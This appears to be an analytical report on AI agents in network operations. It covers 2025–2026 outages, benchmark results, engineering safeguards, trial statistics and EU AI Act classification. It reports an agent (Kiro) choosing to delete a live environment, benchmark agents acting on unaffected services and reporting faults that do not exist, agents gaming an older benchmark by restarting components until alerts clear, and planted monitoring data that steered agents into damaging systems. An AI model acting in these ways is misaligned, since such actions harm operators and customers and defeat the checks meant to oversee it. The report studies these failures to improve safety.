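On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365 customers around the world began to lose access to services such as Exchange and Copilot (Kelly 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*). Microsoft said the next day that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. At that stage, the company blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade but had not finished its review.

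Information Age obtained the preliminary report, which Microsoft had released only to account administrators (*Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, 2026). In July Microsoft had updated the gateway servers through which traffic enters Microsoft 365. The update contained a defect that could freeze a server under certain loads. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used older, weaker hardware that was less prone to it. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

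About 15 hours before the main outage, a fault in Teams moved its traffic onto the gateway that also serves Exchange. Nearly 14% of that gateway's server capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. Servers began to freeze, and traffic management sent their users to servers that still worked. If a fraction $f$ of servers is out and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries

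$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times its normal load. With 14% missing, that is about 1.16 times. In under two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding, which would put five times the normal load on the rest. When engineers brought servers back, many froze again as soon as they received traffic.

This mechanism requires no agent, which makes Microsoft's denial more credible than it would be on its own. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Microsoft had not specified the purpose of the July update. Outsiders also have only the company's word that AI played no part in writing the update.

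Other failures followed within days, at the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and many people online suspected AI agents. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing. Experts quoted in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) were sceptical. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb called such cascading failures "a decades-old phenomenon". Figures from the outage tracker Downdetector also offer little evidence of a sudden wave. The week to 16 November had the most US problem reports in a year, nearly six million, but the preceding 30 days contained only three major outages, compared with the usual five.

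AI may have contributed indirectly to some of these cases, even if no agent touched the network that failed. AI tools now find security flaws quickly, which puts companies and governments under pressure to install patches in a hurry. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA outage to patches for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a widely used programming language.

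### What an agent adds

Automated systems caused destructive failures before language models existed. In February 2026, a clean-up job at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, wrongly treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, and the disruption lasted six hours (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). The result was similar to the Kiro case, but the software arrived at it in a different way.

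| Case | Harmful step | Did the step exist in code beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Deleting the address plan in force | Yes, though AWS had not caught the dangerous timing |
| AWS, December 2025 | Deleting a live environment | Apparently not; by the Financial Times' account, Kiro chose it |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Withdrawing customers' addresses | Yes, in a clean-up job |
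| Amazon retail, March 2026 | Following outdated advice | No, an AI tool produced the advice |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Moving traffic onto struggling servers | Yes, as normal traffic management |

The advantage shown in the last column is limited. AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft could have read the faulty code in advance, but that didn't prevent their outages. Readable code helped afterwards, when AWS found the timing error, switched off the DNS automation worldwide and could keep it off until programmers had corrected the error. A company can take away an agent's permission to delete things just as quickly. Correcting the judgement that led to the deletion is harder, because there is no faulty line to rewrite and the same model may choose a different plan next time.

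Agents also make the October timing error more likely in one respect. The Enactor failed because it acted on a check that had become outdated during a delay. An agent may spend minutes reading logs, running tests and drafting a plan before making its first change, while engineers and other software keep changing the network. The system that carries out the change should therefore compare the network's current state with the state the agent read, and refuse the change if they differ. This check is ordinary engineering and doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

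The reliability engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, worries more about failed repairs. Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many routine problems. A controller has to be complex to handle many different conditions, and agents are complex enough to attempt repairs that nobody has scripted, but this complexity also makes them hard to predict. Hochstein expects that an agent will one day try to fix a problem it can't solve and make things worse before a person gets involved. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done since, possibly while it was still making changes.

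This is a forecast, and Hochstein cites no outage that happened this way, but the two large outages show where it could happen. At AWS the engineers had no procedure to follow, so an agent would have had to improvise as they did. At Microsoft the obvious repair, restarting servers and sending traffic back to them, failed repeatedly, and an agent might have kept trying it. Or it might have done better than the staff, who took about three hours to work out that servers were overloaded because others were missing, not because traffic had grown. Conventional automation made both outages worse, by removing healthy equipment at AWS and redirecting traffic at Microsoft. An agent's mistakes would be more varied than that automation's, and so harder to block one by one.

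### What case reports can establish

The Kiro case, if the reported facts are right, shows that an agent can inherit an engineer's permissions, choose a destructive repair and carry it out on a live service. One case is enough to establish that this path exists, and an operator that uses agents in a similar way has good reason to close it. No number of such cases can show how often it happens, because a rate also needs a denominator. If agents cause $k$ outages in $n$ live changes, the rate is

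$$r = \frac{k}{n}.$$

Two outages in 10,000 changes should alarm an operator, but two in ten million would be a rate 1,000 times lower. Amazon's public statements on the two disputes don't give the number of changes agents made, so readers can't check the company's remark that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. A fair comparison would also need the rate for human engineers on jobs of similar difficulty, since staff may give agents the easy tasks or the tedious ones.

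Amazon's "coincidence" argument deserves more credit than it received. If AI tools were used in half of all changes and had no effect on the risk, they would be involved in about half of all outages, and two outages picked at random would both involve AI one time in four. Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, according to Engadget, so some outages were bound to involve it by coincidence. A count of outages "involving AI" is therefore very weak evidence that AI caused them. The December case is stronger evidence because the newspaper's sources said the agent itself chose the harmful step.

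The publicly known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. AWS promises a public summary when an event has broad and significant customer impact, and The Stack found that it publishes about one a year. A fault in a cost-tracking tool in one region falls far short of that standard (whether it must be reported to a regulator is a separate legal question). The public learned of this one because employees spoke to a newspaper. Telecom operators may have had similar small failures that nobody leaked, so the lack of a telecom case here is weak evidence of safety.

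Haranas attributes the major cloud incidents of 2026 mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems. This suggests that agents were not a leading cause of the biggest failures, although "software bug" is a broad label. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a breakdown by the software company Splunk that attributes 43% of downtime events to network and IT problems, 30% to cybersecurity and 24% to application or infrastructure failures. None of these categories separates changes made by agents from changes made by engineers.

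Companies and anonymous employees both have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon has the logs and has made specific claims that an investigator could check. But it also sells Kiro, so apart from any legal responsibility, it has a commercial reason to blame user error rather than the agent. Employees may know about failures that their employer would rather not discuss, and they take a risk by speaking. But they may have seen only part of an incident or may resent pressure to use the tools, and readers can't question them. Four sources may also not be independent, because all of them may have read the same internal report.

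The deletion from Amazon's March briefing note is ambiguous, even though documents written before a dispute begins are usually better evidence than statements made during it. Someone may have removed a true but embarrassing statement, or corrected a draft that blamed AI too hastily.

Incident databases can then record disputed claims as facts. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary of the Kiro case. According to this summary, Kiro made "unauthorized changes", although the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed it to make changes and Amazon said that the engineer's access role was too broad. The entry also refers to at least two AWS outages, a number Amazon disputes, and classifies the event as harm to critical infrastructure. A researcher who counted such entries would be measuring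 press coverage, some of it summarized inaccurately.

A better record of the December outage would include the engineers' request, the agent's tool calls and their outputs, the permissions in force and any approvals. It would probably show whether Kiro misread the environment and whether a person could have stopped it. To estimate how often agents' changes cause problems, AWS would also have to record the harmless ones, which nobody has a reason to leak.

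## What controlled tests show about network agents

Researchers can deliberately break a copy of a network and test an agent on it as often as they like, whereas nobody outside Amazon can rerun the Kiro outage. Bilal and colleagues, whose autonomy scale runs from read-only copilots to closed-loop controllers, reviewed the published evidence on network agents and asked whether assurance increases with the authority an agent receives.

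The team searched 16 groups of sources, including academic databases, publishers and standards bodies, for work from January 2020 to 28 August 2026. The search log lists 4,886 records. Removing duplicates left 2,914, and screening titles and abstracts left 595. After reading the full texts and auditing its own references, the team kept 185 records as evidence.

These records differ widely in what they can prove. Only 28 directly evaluate a language model on network or IT operations. Another 95 test conventional operational tools such as network verifiers, 53 come from other fields, and 9 are standards or official guidance. A study of a verifier can show that it catches bad configurations, but not that an agent has ever worked safely with the verifier checking its changes.

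Of the 28 direct records, 13 describe operational systems, and the rest are benchmarks, frameworks and safety evaluations. One of the 13 systems is a copilot, seven are analysts and five can draft or carry out limited changes. Four of those five executed changes. None of the 13 demonstrates broad closed-loop control with independent assurance, and none of the evaluations covers the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back.

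Evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, but weaker for agents that come closer to changing a live system. Bilal and colleagues call this a capability–assurance gap. Six of the eight read-only systems had some connection to production, whereas four of the five with write capabilities ran only in controlled settings.

The survey doesn't show that closed loops are unsafe, or that none exist. Companies run systems they never describe in public, and a single missed publication could overturn a finding of "none". The survey's reviewers also did not screen the records independently of one another or register their method in advance. A few misjudged records would change the counts, though probably not the overall pattern.

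### Five recent benchmarks

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and scores the results the same way. Two recent benchmarks test site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping an online service running. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 90 separate incidents to diagnose and repair in live cloud applications. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of an application for 90 minutes while about 60 faults arrive and overlap.

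The other three benchmarks use emulated networks, in which real routing software runs on virtual devices. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 200 trouble tickets, 120 of which are wrong or misleading. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to configure several routers at once in the manufacturers' command languages. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent the same and varies the interface through which it can change the network.

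| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Main result | Harmful changes scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 90 cloud incidents | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Diagnosis 38–73%, repair 40–79% | Only through a check that the system ended up healthy |
| Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults per run | GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.5 | Best score 41.3 out of 100; at most 2.4% of faults repaired | Yes, including actions on unaffected services |
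| Tseng and colleagues | 200 tickets on eight networks | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 | 0.93 out of 1 on accurate tickets, 0.82 on healthy networks | No, agents only proposed repairs |
| Liu and colleagues | 480 configuration tasks | DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3 | Best pass rate 85.2% | Partly |
| Bracciale and colleagues | Two kinds of task, 88 runs | One model throughout | 0 of 6 with a raw command line, 6 of 6 with a restricted interface | Yes, damage to existing services |

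GPT-5.6 Luna, tested in September 2026, is among the newest models in the table. Companies have since released stronger models, so current agents may perform better than these scores indicate.

Scores from 2025 no longer describe what network agents can do. In *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 averaged between 13% and 38% on large, realistic tasks. In December of that year, *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were better at noticing network faults but still struggled to locate them. By August 2026, the agents that Tseng and colleagues tested were close to perfect at diagnosing a real fault from an accurate ticket. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the tasks and scoring differ.

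### Finding a fault and repairing it

In the tests by Clark and colleagues, an agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist of nine questions. Its grades matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. The agent then attempts a repair, and software checks whether the fault is gone and the service has recovered. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Sonnet 4.6, performed best, getting both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs.

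Claude Code succeeded at both steps 60.8% of the time on problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but only 28.2% of the time on 13 problems of new kinds, such as failing hardware or two faults that make each other worse. In one of the new problems, a disk returned occasional read errors. The agents attributed the errors to the application's error handling, and none suggested examining the disk.

The long-running test was harder still. Tian and colleagues woke each agent every two minutes, gave it the accumulated alerts and allowed it 110 seconds to act. An agent earns a third of a point for grouping a fault's alerts into an incident, another third for locating the cause and the last third for a repair, but it must earn them in that order. For a set of faults $F$ the score is

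$$100\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\frac{a_f+a_fb_f+a_fb_fc_f}{3}$$

where $a_f$, $b_f$ and $c_f$ are 1 if the agent grouped, located and repaired fault $f$, and 0 if it did not. The term $d$ is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment, which halves the score.

The top system scored 41.3. It used fixed rules to group alerts and called a language model (Kimi K2.5) once per turn to plan a repair. A runbook of fixed rules with no language model came second with 33.5, and the best system using GPT-5.6 Luna scored 31.3. Most of the points came from grouping and locating faults, and no system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

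The design partly explains that last figure. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, and about six were active at once on average. Tian and colleagues chose this pace to strain the agents. They also capped spending at $8 per run, though an operator could allow more time and money. In shorter runs with five faults each, one simple agent handled 16.7% of the faults from start to finish, compared with none in the full test, but those runs differed in other ways too. The low repair rate is therefore better evidence of how agents perform in a crisis, when an operator would most want help, than of how they would handle a single fault at a quiet time.

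Tian and colleagues also tested whether users were better off with an agent than without one. They ran the same faults with no agent and compared how much traffic failed or slowed down. Four of the methods increased this disruption by between 24% and 50% when running on Kimi K2.5, but reduced it by between 6% and 23% on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each figure averages only three runs, one per application, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

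No agent attempted a forbidden operation, but some acted on services that the fault had not affected, which a check for banned commands alone would have missed. These actions made up 22% of the simple agent's interventions when it ran on Kimi K2.5 and 35% when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Wrong tickets and misleading data

Benchmark designers usually assume that something is broken, but in 72 of the scenarios that Tseng and colleagues built, the network was healthy and the ticket was wrong. One ticket, for example, reported that a gateway kept dropping out when it was stable. Three agents worked through each scenario three times. Among the runs that produced an answer, Claude Code reported a fault that didn't exist in 11%, a simpler agent on GPT-5 in 16% and a specialised troubleshooting agent, SADE, in 24%.

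The agents usually disproved the reported symptom, but then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to blame. SADE and Claude Code ran on the same model with the same basic tools, so SADE's extra troubleshooting playbooks, which helped it recognise real faults, are also the likely reason for its higher rate of false alarms.

Tseng and colleagues then rewrote the false tickets in different styles. A confident but mistaken ticket caused little extra trouble, because the agents could test its claim against the network. But when the writer sounded unsure and left out every address and device name, the average rate of false diagnoses rose to 47%, and Claude Code's rate reached 74%. An operator could probably prevent some of these errors with a ticket form that has a field for the affected address.

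Tickets that named the wrong device or cause did little harm when a real fault existed, because the fault left evidence that the agents could find. False alarms on healthy networks produced only bad advice in this benchmark, but an agent with write access could start trying to repair equipment that works.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which attackers planted false monitoring data that steered agents into harming the systems they managed. A filter that cleaned the data blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

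Data can also mislead agents without an attacker. Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated disturbances to their incidents, such as a component restarting or a few lost packets. Diagnosis got worse for every combination of agent and model, and Claude Code's score fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several cases they found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were already investigating. The disproving test that Bilal and colleagues recommend targets this weakness.

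### When the diagnosis is wrong

Agents sometimes repair a fault even after misdiagnosing it. Across the agents that Clark and colleagues tested, repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy without understanding the cause. In other cases it noticed that the fault persisted, formed a new theory and tried again. One agent, Stratus, averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

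Failed repair attempts only take up time on a test system, but on a live network each one is another change based on a mistaken theory, and it may affect customers even if a later attempt works. Counting only successful repairs does not capture this difference.

Some older benchmarks also give credit for remedies that leave the fault in place. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in one of them by repeatedly restarting components until the alert cleared.

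Conversely, agents can name the right component and type of fault without having gathered the evidence to support it, as *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) found in testing eleven models on 754 fault cases. An engineer who has to approve a change can't easily tell such an answer from a lucky guess, which is a practical reason to require the evidence trace as well as the conclusion.

### The same task, a different result

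Agents are less consistent than scripts, which usually do the same thing each time under the same conditions. Tseng and colleagues ran each of their 200 scenarios three times per agent, and in 8% of scenario-agent pairs, the score varied by at least half the full scale between runs. An operator who tried such a case once could have seen either a good diagnosis or a poor one.

Small settings also affect performance. In the configuration tests by Liu and colleagues, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model passed 85.2% of tasks with its "thinking" mode off and 73.8% with it on. With the mode on, the model sometimes issued several actions in one turn, which the test software did not allow, and after receiving the error message it submitted the task without configuring anything. The lower score therefore does not clearly show that longer reasoning made the model worse at networking. The mode helped the two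 smaller Qwen3 models and the smaller DeepSeek model, so an operator couldn't have predicted the effect from general experience.

Small samples are another source of variation. Claude Code's success on the 13 unfamiliar cloud problems rose from 28.2% to 48.7% when Clark and colleagues added background disturbances, though it is hard to see why they would help. Each percentage is based on 39 runs, so the rise amounts to eight more successes and may mean very little. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with their older models. Two agents looked about equally safe on 150 cloud tasks, but one was noticeably less safe on 2,000 tasks.

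### Safeguards outside the model

An agent's judgement varies, so the most useful safeguards do not depend on it. A simple one is to restrict the instructions the agent can give. Bracciale and colleagues gave an agent a live network connecting 25 of a customer's sites and asked it to add two sites, move two and remove one. In one version, the agent could type any command on a device. In the other, it filled in a structured request, and separate software translated the request into commands, checked the result and reversed the change if the check failed.

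The agent failed all six times with the raw command line and succeeded all six times with the structured request. If the interface made no difference, six results in the same direction would be unlikely:

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.031$$

The structured version also needed only three steps, whereas the other used all 40 it was allowed. The experiment can't show how much the request format, the checks, the rollback and the engineering work behind them each contributed. An agent also can't use structured requests for a repair that their designers did not foresee.

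Bracciale and colleagues also looked for damage to other customers' services and found none in any of their 88 runs, even when agents had the raw command line. They credit the network, which kept each customer's routes in a separate table, and the agents' tendency to give up on tasks they couldn't finish. An agent that changes routing shared by all customers, like the one in the hypothetical outage, would have no such protection.

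Formal checking has the longest record of any safeguard in conventional networks. A verifier treats the configuration as a set of logical rules and works out what would happen to every packet those rules cover, not just to a single test packet, so it can find a broken path that nobody thought to test. It still doesn't check properties that nobody wrote down. Liu and colleagues admit a similar limit in their scoring, where a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes or cut off places outside the task.

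The verifier also needs to cover the steps along the way. If a change passes through states $s_1$ to $s_T$ and $C$ is the set of safety rules, the change is safe only if

$$s_t \models C \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \ldots, T$$

which means that every intermediate state must obey the rules, and not only the last one. Zhou and colleagues scored their agents in this way. Some of the older models gave correct answers that broke safety rules, and one type of error was to delete a running component and interrupt the service.

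A digital copy of a network lets an operator test a change before it affects customers, as in the Swisscom trial. Benchmarks also rely on copies, and in both cases the copy can differ from the real system. Zhou and colleagues warn that real systems have monitoring gaps, hidden dependencies and settings that have drifted over time, all of which are hard to reproduce.

Releasing a change to a small part of the network first can catch some of those differences, because that part is real. But it only works if the fault appears there. Suppose a change breaks one router in 200, because of a rare combination of hardware and software. The chance that a randomly chosen first group of $k$ routers contains at least one of them is about

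$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^k$$

which is 5% for ten routers and 39% for a hundred. Operators can improve the odds by including every type of equipment in the first group. Waiting longer also helps with faults that need heavy traffic to appear, though Microsoft's faulty update ran for more than three months before it caused an outage. Some routing changes also spread to neighbouring devices, so the first group may not contain the damage.

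Automatic rollback limits how long a bad change lasts. Some routers support a "confirmed commit", which restores the old configuration unless the device receives a second confirmation within a set time. This protects against a change that cuts off the operator's access, because the device needs no instruction to undo it. Bracciale and colleagues included this method in their classification of interfaces but did not test it.

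Evidence on how much rollback helps agents is mixed. Clark and colleagues credit Stratus's undo-and-retry mechanism for the highest repair rate in their tests, 78.5%. But Claude Code reached 75.6% on the same model without that mechanism. With background disturbances, Stratus's repair rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%. The mechanism may well have helped, but testing this properly would require switching it off and leaving the rest of Stratus unchanged.

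An agent must also choose rollback in time if nothing triggers it automatically. Tian and colleagues describe two runs in which the agent needed to roll back a faulty software version. In one, the agent did so three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety layer rejected. It then tried the rollback too late for it to take effect before the test ended the fault.

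Rollback can't recover unsaved data or undo the failure of emergency calls made in the meantime, so it should come after the other checks. Bilal and colleagues could not find tests of the full sequence. The nearest example comes from cloud engineering. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a system that combines identity checks, narrow permissions and isolation. In the system's evaluation, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure.

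### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent trials without a harmful change. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Bracciale and colleagues recommend it for deciding how many runs a safety test needs. In their own pilot, the structured interface caused no damage in ten runs, but this is weak evidence of safety. The approximation is rough for so few runs, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the rate of damage.

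Now take an operator whose agent makes 200 changes a day. After 300 clean trials the upper bound is 1%, which still allows two bad changes a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that. To support a limit of one bad change a year, the operator must divide by the year's total of 73,000 changes:

$$n = \frac{3}{1/73{,}000} = 219{,}000$$

One failure among those trials would raise the number required to about 346,000, because the bound becomes roughly $4.74/n$. Bracciale and colleagues suggest a stricter target for damage to other services, about one in 100,000 changes, which would take 300,000 trials without a failure.

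Computing power may not be the main obstacle to testing on this scale. A diagnosis run in the tests by Tseng and colleagues took about six minutes and cost roughly 28 cents. At that rate, 219,000 runs would cost about $60,000 and take two and a half years on one machine, or nine days on a hundred. Trials that make and check real changes on a copy of a large network would cost more, but a big operator could probably afford many of them.

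Independence is harder to buy. Liu and colleagues made their 480 tasks from 96 templates, with five versions of each that differ in details such as addresses. An agent that misunderstands one template will probably fail several of its versions. If $m$ is the number of versions per template and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

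With $\rho$ at 0.5, the 480 tasks are equivalent to 160 independent ones, and with $\rho$ at 1 they are equivalent to only 96. A perfect record would then support an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, not the 0.6% that 480 independent tasks would support. The same problem arises when an operator generates thousands of trials from a few dozen past incidents. Using a second model doesn't fully solve it, since different models may share some blind spots.

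Trials also have to resemble the work the agent will do. Success on single faults is little evidence that an agent can handle six at once, and results on unfamiliar cloud problems show that performance can drop sharply. However many trials the law requires, their number is little evidence of reliability without a description of what they contained.

A model update restarts the count because the bound applies only to the system that was tested, including its model, settings, instructions, tools and permissions. When Tian and colleagues replaced Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, some methods went from harmful to helpful, even though they had the same tools and faced the same faults. A new model can also make an agent worse. Their simple agent reduced disruption by 13% with Kimi K2.5 but slightly increased it with GPT-5.6 Luna.

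Model providers release updates faster than an operator can collect enough live experience with each version. At 200 changes a day, collecting 219,000 changes would take three years, and few providers go that long without updating a model. Replaying stored trials on each new version is much faster and shows directly which cases got worse. But if engineers have used those trials to improve the agent, a good result partly reflects that tuning, so the operator has to withhold some trials from the engineers.

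Independent checks reduce the burden. Suppose 300 clean trials have limited the agent's rate of bad changes to 1%, and a verifier catches 95% of bad changes. The number that reaches the network falls from two a day to

$$200 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.1$$

a day, or about 36 a year. A second check that also misses 5% would bring this below two a year, provided that it misses different changes from the first. Two checks that read the same outdated inventory may both approve the same mistake, and then the second adds almost nothing. The operator therefore has to test the checks together, with faults in the data they share, before multiplying their success rates.

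## Whether the EU AI Act treats a network agent as high-risk

The EU AI Act requires companies to test a high-risk AI system before they release it, against thresholds they have chosen beforehand. The duty does not cover a network agent outside the high-risk category, however many people depend on the network it runs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would place most network agents outside the category. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the definition on which the classification depends. The new wording supports a serious argument that an agent with write access to a public phone network is high-risk.

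The Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The company that uses the system is the deployer. For a network agent, the provider is normally the integrator and the deployer is normally the operator, though an operator that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer.

### From Article 6 to the safety component

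Article 6(2) makes the AI systems described in Annex III high-risk, subject to a narrow exemption. Point 2 of that annex covers AI systems that the provider intends as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that runs part of a critical network therefore falls under point 2 only if its provider intends it as a safety component.

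Article 6(1) separately covers AI in products that need an outside assessment under EU product law, and the Commission mentions radio equipment as a possible case. Under the July law, an assessment that concerns only radio spectrum or interference no longer counts. Point 2 matters more for network agents because they are usually separate software.

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". In July, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the first condition and left the second unchanged. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. They said the old definition was unclear and could make more systems high-risk than the risks justified.

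The Digital Omnibus amendments also added three paragraphs to Article 6. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, shows them in context. One is the rule on radio spectrum, and the other two concern safety components. Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An integrator therefore can't establish that its agent isn't high-risk just by calling it an automation tool.

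Recital 55 of the Act, in the version at ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as those that directly protect either its physical integrity or the health and safety of persons and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Recitals are explanatory text that helps courts interpret the Act's articles but can't override them.

### Three conditions in the draft guidelines

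The Commission's overview of point 2 mentions two conditions, but the text below it adds another. An AI system has to meet all three:

1. The provider intends it to be a safety component.
2. The intended use concerns the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or one of the other listed sectors.
3. The intended user is a company that a member state has identified as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

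A network agent easily meets the second condition, since public networks and cloud services are on the list of digital infrastructure, but the other two conditions are harder to meet.

To decide whether an AI system performs a safety function, the European Commission asks whether it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm or damage. A system can qualify by detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance that averts them, preventing harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, or supervising another system that performs a safety function. An agent that detects a worn optical part from its fading signal would not normally qualify, because the maintenance has to avert physical harm and a worn optical part normally causes only lost packets. Assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent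 the harm.

The Commission bases this narrow reading partly on the structure of the Act. Because the Act is based on product-safety law, the Commission starts from what a component protects, not from everything that might follow if it fails. Annex III is a closed list, which the Commission wants to keep short so that most AI systems in the listed sectors avoid unnecessary burdens. Recital 55 distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components, so the Commission excludes any system used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that can disconnect a hacked server would therefore be outside the category if it were used only for that purpose.

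The third condition has less support in the law. The Act borrows its definition of critical infrastructure from the resilience directive, and the Commission infers that only infrastructure run by a designated critical entity counts. Under that definition, however, equipment or a network counts if an essential service needs it. Recital 55 likewise refers to the directive's list of sectors, not to governments' decisions about individual companies. A regional mobile network could therefore meet the definition even if no government had designated its owner.

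The condition is also hard to apply because a provider has to classify its agent before selling it, but an operator's status as a critical entity may be confidential. The Commission says that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements regardless, and that a designated operator can demand compliance in its contract without explaining why. But if the operator doesn't ask, the provider may sell the same agent to two competing operators without knowing that it is high-risk at one of them.

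If an integrator markets its product as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't exclude a use that the sales material promotes. Sales claims can also give an agent a safety function. For example, an integrator that advertises an agent as a way to keep emergency calls connected is saying that the agent is meant to reduce risks to people's health.

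### The Commission's examples

The draft gives only one example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure, a fire-alarm controller in a cloud centre. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk are closer to what network agents do. The table adds examples from roads and electricity, where the Commission gives fuller reasons.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
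| Fire-alarm controller in a cloud centre | Yes | Prevents damage to the centre and harm to people |
| Management of trouble tickets | No | Improves service, with no direct safety function |
| Network optimisation | No | Same |
| Help with a technical guide for network maintenance | No | Same |
| Prediction of network load | No | Same |
| Detection of unauthorised access | No | Used solely for cybersecurity |
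| Control of traffic lights according to road traffic | Yes | Limits physical harm to road users |
| Analysis of road traffic without triggering changes | No | Provides insights but no direct protection |
| Warnings to a grid control centre about a likely outage | No | Staff decide what to do, and a false warning causes no outage |

In the road and electricity examples, whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on whether it can act on the infrastructure. The traffic-light controller can, whereas the traffic analysis and the outage warning only inform people or other systems. The digital examples don't make this distinction. "Network optimisation" could mean a tool that recommends an antenna setting to an engineer or a closed loop that adjusts thousands of antennas in a storm. An agent with write access to routing is more like the traffic-light controller than like a load forecast.

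Human approval doesn't affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because the Commission looks only at the intended purpose. An agent has the same purpose whether or not an engineer approves its changes. By contrast, permissions and checks determine an agent's level on the autonomy scale of Bilal and colleagues.

A human approval step can help a provider use the exemption in Article 6(3), but it isn't enough on its own. The exemption covers AI systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment. In its commentary *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little in this sector, since a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than perform a narrow supporting task.

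A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system. But one that decides its agent isn't a safety component seems to have neither duty, because the agent then falls outside Annex III. Regulators may therefore have no record of the argument integrators are most likely to use.

An integrator cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The Commission assesses AI systems with a combined purpose as one system, including agents that coordinate through linked actions. For example, if one agent in a data centre sorts alarms and another uses its output to shut down overheating equipment, the pair could be high-risk even though sorting alarms alone would not be.

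### The hypothetical outage

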